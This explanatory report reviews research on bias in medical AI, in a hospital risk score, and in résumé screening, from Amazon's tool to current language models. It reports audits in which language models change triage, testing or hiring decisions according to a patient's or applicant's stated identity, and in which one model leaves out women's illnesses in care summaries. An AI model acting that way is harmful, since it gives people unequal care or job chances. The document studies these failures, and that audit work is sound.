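The researchers attribute the original gap to a lack of diverse training data, partly because three training methods designed to protect badly served groups had failed to close it. But *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the training images had no recorded skin types, so the researchers had to balance the sources of the images instead. Fine-tuning also introduced the networks to rare cancers and Stanford's style of photograph along with dark skin. Fine-tuning on the same number of light-skin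 photographs from the same clinics would show how much of the improvement was due to skin colour.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models show no consistent pattern. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports accuracies of 53%, 46%, 55%, 54%, 49% and 48% for types I to VI, so the model did slightly worse than average on dark skin but worst on type II. *DermINO* (2025) reports stable performance across all six types. Both used images from Fitzpatrick17k, which come from online atlases and lack biopsy confirmation of the cancers. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, still finds that accuracy tends to be higher on types I to III than on types IV to VI.

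Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, reused the Stanford photographs to test four networks, three of them recent general or dermatological models. They left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. Balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-type groups, but the worst group was the lightest for one network and the darkest for another. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so even if a network were equally accurate on all three groups, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst.

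Unfamiliar diseases were a bigger problem. A network trained on skin cancers had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on cancers and similar growths but only 0.21 on a collection of mostly rashes and infections, even after the simple classifier was trained on labelled examples of them. A model trained on a wide range of skin conditions reached 0.36. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin colour. The two effects are hard to compare, though, because the skin-colour test had two possible answers and the disease test had seven. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, supports the narrower claim that networks have particular difficulty with diagnoses missing from their training data.

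*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three inexpensive general-purpose AI models on skin photographs that patients had taken themselves. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named the top diagnosis of two dermatologists in 29.1% of comparisons, and a third dermatologist did so in 28.6%. Only about 18 of the 78 patients had type V or VI skin, too few to tell whether the model worked equally well for them.

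### Training sets with exact ratios of sex and age

Comparing already trained networks cannot isolate the effect of one group's share of the training data. Larrazabal and colleagues had controlled that share directly for chest X-rays, and Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) did the same for skin lesions in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They took dermoscopic images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration and removed duplicates and repeat images of the same patient, which left 35,884 lesions, 7,074 of them malignant.

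The researchers wanted to vary the ratio of men to women while keeping the balance of age and diagnosis fixed, and to discard as few images as possible. They used linear programming, which maximises a quantity under a set of proportional constraints. The program calculated how many images to take from each category, such as benign lesions in women over 60, to include the largest number of malignant lesions. The constraints required equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, equal numbers of patients above and below 60 within each sex, and the chosen sex ratio.

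Under these constraints, at most 2,206 cancers could come from men, so a dataset that was three-quarters male could contain at most 2,941 cancers (2,206 ÷ 0.75). The all-male dataset was the smallest, so the researchers cut the others to match its 2,206 malignant and 2,206 benign lesions. The seven datasets were 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% female. All the test sets had equal numbers of men and women, and the researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits.

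They also compared three ways of training:

- The baseline network learned only to separate malignant from benign lesions.
- The "reinforcing" network learned to predict the patient's sex as well, with both tasks counting equally. The hope was that features useful for two tasks would be less specific to the majority.
- The "adversarial" network incurred a penalty whenever its internal features revealed the patient's sex, which was meant to stop it from relying on sex.

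Overall AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 for all three networks. When women made up 25% or less of the training data, all three produced better results for men. The baseline and reinforcing networks did about equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95%. Women got better results than men only when the baseline network was trained on the all-female dataset. The adversarial network closed the gap when the data was mostly female but often favoured men otherwise.

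Raumanns and colleagues conclude that imbalance in the data is the main cause of the sex gaps. That fits the results on the male-majority datasets, but imbalance alone does not explain why a shortage of men did much less harm than a shortage of women. The 2026 paper has no significance tests, but *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024) tested the differences in a smaller version of the experiment. The baseline's advantage for men was significant with 0% and 25% women but not with 50% or 75%.

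With 5% women in the training data, the reinforcing network classified nearly everyone as male. Its average squared error in predicting sex was 0.001 for men and 0.959 for women, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that this failure is why the network did so little to reduce the bias. But with 95% women, it classified nearly everyone as female, and diagnoses were still equally good for both sexes.

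Dataset size may also matter. Raumanns and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, showed no significant sex gap. The scaling law of Rolf and colleagues would predict this, since even if women make up a small share of such a dataset, it contains thousands of images of them.

To test the effect of age, the researchers built three training sets with equal numbers of men and women. In the first, 35% of the images came from patients aged 50 or under and 5% from patients over 80. The second reversed these shares, and the third drew equally from five age brackets. AUC was highest for the youngest patients and lowest for the oldest, whichever set the network trained on. The age mix still had some effect, as the baseline and reinforcing networks did better on patients in their seventies when trained on the balanced set than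 on the set weighted towards younger patients.

Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes, which may hide the signs of cancer. The youngest age group may also have been an easier test, because its cancers came mostly from patients close to 50, while its benign lesions came from people of all ages up to 50. A network could therefore separate them partly by how old the skin looked. Matching malignant and benign cases by exact age would remove this shortcut.

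### Doctors who take advice from AI

A doctor often makes the diagnosis, so care can be uneven even when the network is even-handed. Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries and showed them photographs of skin disease. The full set of 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, with roughly equal numbers for each skin type. The doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses, saw a suggestion from an AI system, and chose whether to adopt it.

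Without help, dermatologists included the correct disease among their three answers 38% of the time, and primary-care doctors did so 19% of the time. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on skin types V and VI than on types I to IV. The gap was seven points for primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients.

The AI system was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy for every skin type. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But the primary-care doctors gained about five points less on dark skin than on light, which widened the gap in their accuracy between the two. The dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors know too little about disease on dark skin to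 tell which suggestions they can rule out. If so, making the system more accurate on dark skin would not be enough, and the doctors would need training too.

### Biology, photographs or labels

A gap in accuracy between skin types can have causes other than a shortage of images. The disease might be harder to see on dark skin, the photographs might be worse, or the labels might be wrong more often.

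Wrong labels are a plausible cause of models being less accurate on dark skin, because many image collections rely on dermatologists' opinions of a photograph. The three dermatologists in the Stanford study recognised 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% on dark. If doctors like them labelled a training set, they would record most of the dark-skin cancers as benign. Adding more images labelled the same way would not correct this bias. Researchers could measure its effect by training the same network twice on the same images, once with the doctors' labels and once with biopsy results.

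Even a collection of biopsied cases like Stanford's omits cancers that doctors chose not to biopsy. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, dermatologists shown a type of skin lymphoma were less likely to recommend a biopsy when the patient had dark skin. Finding these missed cancers would require following up patients whose lesions doctors had judged harmless.

Poor photographs are a weaker explanation for the Stanford results, because dermatologists' ratings of photo quality did not differ significantly between light and dark skin, and DeepDerm's training data included images from Stanford. A general quality rating might still miss a specific problem, such as redness that a camera fails to capture on dark skin. Raumanns and colleagues propose photographing the same lesions with several devices, which would separate the camera's effect from the patient's.

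If biology were the limit, a gap in accuracy should remain even after researchers equalised the numbers, diagnoses, labels and photographs. The Stanford results give some reason to doubt that a gap would remain. The dermatologists ranked common diseases about equally well on light and dark skin, and the fine-tuned networks did slightly better on dark skin, so the photographs evidently contain useful signs of cancer.

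A direct test would apply Raumanns and colleagues' method to skin colour, varying the share of images showing dark skin in the training data while keeping the mix of diagnoses exactly the same. They needed 2,206 cancers for each of their datasets on sex, but the Stanford collection has only 48 cancers on dark skin, two-thirds of which are rare types.

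## Deciding which patients get more care

Many US hospitals run programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Patients who get a place may have a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to predict who will need the most care over the coming year. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

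*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Outside researchers can rarely inspect commercial software, but this team had the tool's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict, along with the patients' later medical records. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

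### A risk score that predicted spending

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

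At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was the label the software had learned to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, so spending is a plausible proxy label. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than white patients'. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's $8,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score,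 so the Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score as the white patient.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

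Two common fairness checks would have missed the problem. The scores were well calibrated for cost, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The impact ratio would have suggested bias against white patients. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward, which gives white patients an impact ratio of about 0.63, well below the four-fifths mark. But Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions to white patients' 1.2, and their higher selection rate did not fully reflect their greater need.

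To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff had the same number of chronic conditions. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Retraining on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used the patient's race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

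| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. A hospital that mainly wants to reach its most expensive patients might therefore prefer to predict total cost. Avoidable cost better fits the purpose of these programmes, which save money chiefly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on it also selected more Black patients than the one trained on total cost.

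Even the best of the three models fell far short of the simulated 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which a hospital cannot know in advance. The number of diagnosed conditions is also an imperfect label. Illness is more likely to go undiagnosed in people who see doctors less often, as in the earlier diabetes example, so the true gap in health may have been larger than 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

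Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### Why more Black patients in the data would not have helped

The hospital's data did not lack Black patients, and the software predicted their costs about as well as white patients' costs. More records from Black patients would still have shown lower spending on them than on equally ill white patients, and the software would have learned that pattern more precisely.

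After hearing about the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, features and training method but changed the label to an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Since only the label had changed, this is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

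That reduction was in predictions on past data, so it does not show that more Black patients got care. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better score, which they hoped would go into a future version. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* also describes this collaboration. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers offered free help removing bias from other health-care algorithms.

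Other scores probably had the same fault. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Most of today's scores are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to establish how many still use cost as a label.

### Language models given a patient's identity

A hospital can ask a language model how urgent a case is or which tests to order. The model learns from large amounts of text and has no single label, such as next year's cost, that researchers can inspect and replace. They therefore look for bias by changing the patient's stated identity, keeping the medical facts the same, and comparing the answers. The method comes from studies that sent employers matching résumés under different names.

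Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) published a large test of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a statement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. TechTarget reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic, and that the 32 versions consisted of 31 identities and a control without one.

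The models sometimes changed their recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

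The researchers tested finished models and did not vary the training data, so their results do not show what in that data was responsible. TechTarget links such bias to datasets that underrepresent some groups. But the models might instead have learned the difference in scans from accurate records of past care, if richer patients have historically received more scans.

### Summaries of care records

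A language model can also influence care without recommending anything. Social workers in Britain and the United States use such models to summarise long case notes, and a summary that understates someone's illness could affect how much help that person gets.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority. Each description had a male and a female version that differed only in gender. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

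Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. The two older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Overall, physical health terms were about 5% more common in its summaries of men, and mental health terms were about 8% more common.

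The overall differences were modest, but some individual omissions were serious. In one pair of summaries, Gemma listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but wrote only of "health complications" for the woman. Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men and found 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma had mostly left out or blurred women's illnesses. The study measured wording and did not test whether social workers who read the summaries would give women less care.

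### Tests from 2026

Tests from 2026 had conflicting results on how much a patient's identity matters. Young and Matthews (2026) report the largest null result in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian and a man or a woman. Some versions of the cases stated this directly, and others only hinted at it with a name (and sometimes pronouns).

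Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 looked significant on their own, but none remained significant after Young and Matthews corrected for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings on a 0-to-10 scale. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often.

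The results for opioids were less certain. Young and Matthews could not rule out a difference of up to 16 percentage points in how often some models offered them to different patients. About half the model settings offered the white man an opioid in at least 95% of responses, so other patients could not have been offered one much more often. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity, since the share of responses recommending a high dose for the same white man ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

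Other tests did find differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen judged women to need less pain medication, but Young and Matthews found no such pattern in several Qwen models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps between combinations of sex and race in emergency triage, or deciding who needs care first. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, five models changed their triage decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases when the patient's gender and first name changed.

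Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model's answer changes when the request stays the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which repeating a request changed the answer 2.5% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. By this rough standard, random variation could account for most of the lowest rates in *EQUITRIAGE* but not the highest. In Young and Matthews's own pain study, changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than repeating the request did.

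### Sensitivity to any added phrase

A model that always gives the same answer to the same question may still change its answer when irrelevant wording changes. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of children's emergency cases on a five-level scale. They told the models to ignore the patient's background unless it changed the clinical urgency, then added one phrase about that background. The table shows how often each phrase changed the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, across 352 cases.

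| Phrase added | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Concerns about safety at home | 34.7% | 1.7% | 33.0% |

Adding "Black" changed 19.0% of the answers and adding "White" changed 15.9%, so most of the effect seems to come from adding any phrase at all rather than from race. The two housing phrases also changed about the same number of answers as each other, but stable housing made cases seem less urgent and homelessness made them seem more urgent. A fair test for bias therefore compares one identity with another and checks the direction of the changes as well as their number.

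Medical training did not make a model's answers stable. Adding a phrase about race or language changed the answer of one version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, in 72% of cases. Further training on about 117,000 triage cases helped much more, reducing the share of cases in which such phrases changed Qwen's answer from 19% to 5%. The retrained model still responded to relevant information, raising the urgency in every case when Aljohani and colleagues added that the child was having a seizure.

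But the retrained model learned from urgency levels that nurses had assigned. If nurses had underrated how urgently some groups of children needed care, the model could have learned to do the same from other details in the notes, even while ignoring the word "Black".

### Justified differences between patients

Some changes in a model's answer are medically justified. A doctor may order a pregnancy test for a woman with abdominal pain but not for a man with the same symptoms. Concerns about a child's safety at home may be a good reason to see the child sooner, so Aljohani and colleagues did not treat every change in the answer as bias when a case mentioned those concerns.

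Researchers deal with this in different ways. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. The remaining pairs were comparable, but the study could not show how the models handle cases where gender matters most. Young and Matthews included a case of sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black people, and checked that leaving it out did not change their conclusions. Stanford's Daneshjou Lab wrote 38 prompts about LGBTQIA+ patients, and the patient's identity was relevant to good care in only some of them. When identity is relevant, a model can fail by ignoring it.

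An audit can also check a changed answer against what later happened to the patient. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that did this and found harmful changes when the notes mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not when they mentioned race, language or insurance.

### Bias that a changed identity cannot reveal

A changed-identity test holds the rest of the record fixed, so it cannot detect bias that is already in the record. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn that changing a name can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to alter as a name. For example, if doctors have investigated a Black patient's symptoms less thoroughly, the notes will contain fewer diagnoses, and replacing "Black" with "white" will not restore the missing diagnoses.

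The hospital risk score would have passed such a test because the patient's race was not an input, so changing it could not have changed the score. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their diagnoses and laboratory results.

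## Screening résumés, from Amazon's tool to language models

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters revealed the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which was based on five anonymous sources familiar with it.

A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location. It trained them on résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

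By 2015 Amazon knew that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It edited the software to treat these terms neutrally, but the models could still have used other proxies for sex, such as the verbs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Retellings such as Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attribute this to the risk of further discrimination. Dastin's sources also said that the software often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. It would therefore have been of little use to Amazon even if it had treated women fairly.

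Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The Reuters report does not give the size of the penalty for any term, the number of women affected, or the label that the models learned to predict.

### Too few women or a preference for men

The missing label matters because a shortage of women's résumés, which people often blame for the bias, need not produce a penalty by itself. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 equally able applicants, 900 men and 100 women, and 30 of the women's résumés contain the word "women's". If managers hired 20% of each sex, they hired about six of those 30. Applicants with the word on their résumés were then hired at about the same rate as everyone else, which gives a model that predicts hiring no basis for penalizing the word. With only 30 examples, the managers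 might by chance have hired three or nine, which would make the word look like a drawback or an advantage. More women's résumés would correct that error.

Now suppose the managers hired 20% of the men but only 10% of the women. Résumés containing the word would have a 10% hiring rate, compared with 19% for the others, so the model would give them lower scores. Training on ten times as many résumés from women, judged by the same managers, would only make the penalty more certain.

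A model can also learn a penalty from fair decisions if the company trains it to recognise people who resemble its staff. Suppose it is trained to distinguish the 200 people hired fairly, 20 of them women, from 200 people in the general workforce, half of them women. If 30% of the women in each group use the word, it appears on 3% of the employees' résumés and 15% of the others. The model learns to treat the word as a sign that someone is not an employee. Making the share of women in the two groups more similar would reduce this penalty. Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* describes a similar process, in which software that looks for résumés like those in its training data reproduces the existing workforce. But people outside Amazon don't know what label it used, so they can't tell which of these faults caused the penalty.

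### Auditing a language model with changed names

An employer can now give résumés to a general-purpose language model, which has not learned from that employer's past decisions. Researchers test these models for bias as they test medical models, by changing the identity of the person described. In an influential study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran this kind of test on human recruiters. They sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

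In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested language models in the role of employer. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name for about 6,000 real US job adverts, and asked each model whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, usually gave both candidates in a pair the same answer. Of 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. This difference of 510 pairs made the selection rate 2.1 percentage points higher for White names.

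Other audits set the model a different task:

- An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The journal PNAS Nexus published the study in 2025.
- Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, made models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again.
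- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They selected the 10% of résumés whose numbers were closest to those of the job description, and checked whether each group was equally represented.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked for interview decisions after adding details such as the company's name and culture.
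- Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate a salary for each candidate.
- Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi had models recommend a man or a woman for real Indian job adverts, a study described in eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025).

In the table, "points" are percentage points in the rate of selection, interview or hiring.

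| Study | Models and sample | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models, 554 résumés | White names favoured in 85% of tests, Black names in 9% | Men favoured in 52% of tests, women in 11% |
| An and colleagues | Several, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o; about 361,000 résumés | Black men disadvantaged, 1–2 points | Women favoured, 1–2 points |
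| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Mid-sized open models, 332,044 adverts | – | Men favoured by most models, especially for better-paid jobs |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models | Black candidates favoured, up to 12 points | Women favoured, up to 12 points |
| Rozado | 22 models, 30,690 choices | – | Women chosen 56.9% of the time, men 43.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24,024 pairs for race and 48,048 for sex | White names favoured, 2.1 points | Men favoured, 1.9 points |
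| Gao and colleagues, later models | 13 models for race and 12 for sex, same number of pairs each | No gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.0 points | No gap, or women favoured by up to 5.8 points |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | Varies by model | Salary estimates 1.0–2.8% higher for men |

### Why the audits disagree

Wilson and Caliskan's 85% is the share of tests in which one group did significantly better, whatever the size of the gap, so it cannot be compared with a gap of two percentage points.

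The task can change which sex a model favours. GPT-4o mini was among the models that chose women more often in Rozado's experiment, but in the experiment by Keita and colleagues it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions of résumés. Those versions also differed in wording. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When the researchers separated the two effects on 300 résumés, the masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tried, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. Removing names would therefore leave some of the bias in place, just as Amazon's edit left the bias from verbs.

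The result also depends on whether the models have to choose. When Rozado asked them to score the same CVs one at a time, women's advantage became negligible. The CVs were closely matched, so even a tiny preference could decide the choice. If two CVs both deserve 8 out of 10 and a woman's name adds a hundredth of a point, the scores will look the same, but the woman will win every direct comparison. In the actual comparisons, men's selection rate was 76% of women's, which would fall below the four-fifths mark. The order of the CVs had a larger effect than sex, as the models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

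Names carry information besides race. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as their Black names, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When they switched to White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. Part of the original gap may therefore come from underrepresentation, with models favouring names that appear more often in their training data. But the rarer White names, such as Wilbert and Bennie, may have had other associations, including age. Black applicants also have the rarer names in real life, so a penalty for rarity would still harm them.

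The job and the setting also affect the results. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. The models Rozado tested favoured women more strongly in occupations with more women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that racial gaps changed with the wording of the job advert, while gaps between men and women of the same race were negligible.

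Karvonen and Marks found that an instruction to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, failed once they added realistic details about the employer or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A strict limit leaves room for a larger gap, because a model that accepts nearly everyone cannot favour any group by much. They reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by using a simple artificial dataset to find the model's internal patterns associated with race and sex, and then suppressing those patterns. An employer that rents a closed model has no access to these patterns and would have to rely on the developer to suppress them.

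Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal between older and newer models to post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. In their account, GPT-3.5 reproduced the prejudice in its training text, and developers then overcorrected. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they suspect the same cause.

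The evidence for this is thin. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and An and colleagues found a preference for women in a set of models that included GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Indian study found that many newer open models favoured men. None of these audits compared the same model before and after post-training, which would be the most direct test.

### Small averages and unstable decisions

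A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. In the test by Gao and colleagues, swapping a White name for a Black one changed the answer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in 15% of pairs. About 2,180 of the changes favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 favoured the White one, so most cancelled out, leaving a gap of only three points. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. The study did not test swapping one White name for another, which would show how many.

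Adding any name to a résumé can also change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified candidate and raised a Claude model's score for a well-qualified one.

The same instability appears when a model only summarises a résumé for someone else to judge. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the praise and criticism varied, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently harming any one group, so an audit based on average selection rates might miss the problem.

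### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often have a person review the software's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether reviewers would correct biased recommendations. They recruited 575 US adults online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave them four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

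Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw AI recommendations with different levels of bias, which the researchers had set in advance. The moderate level matched the bias of the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's audit. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share recommending White candidates | Chance that a participant chose more White candidates |
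|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Participants who chose "more White candidates" picked two White men and one other candidate. So when the AI recommended only White candidates, participants selected about 95% of the qualified White men and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor shifted towards them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

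The qualified candidates were designed to be equally good, so a participant might sensibly use the AI's recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would follow a recommendation to reject a clearly stronger candidate. The participants were also not professional recruiters, although the doctors who reviewed the hospital risk scores were professionals and corrected little of the bias.

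### Many employers using one vendor

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this helps less if both use the same screening software. Workday, which faces a discrimination lawsuit, is one of the vendors that serve many employers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "maximum homogenization" for the extreme case, in which every company accepts or rejects the same people.

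*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million real applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics used the resemblance method from the earlier example, training a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The company also tried to remove bias from each model.

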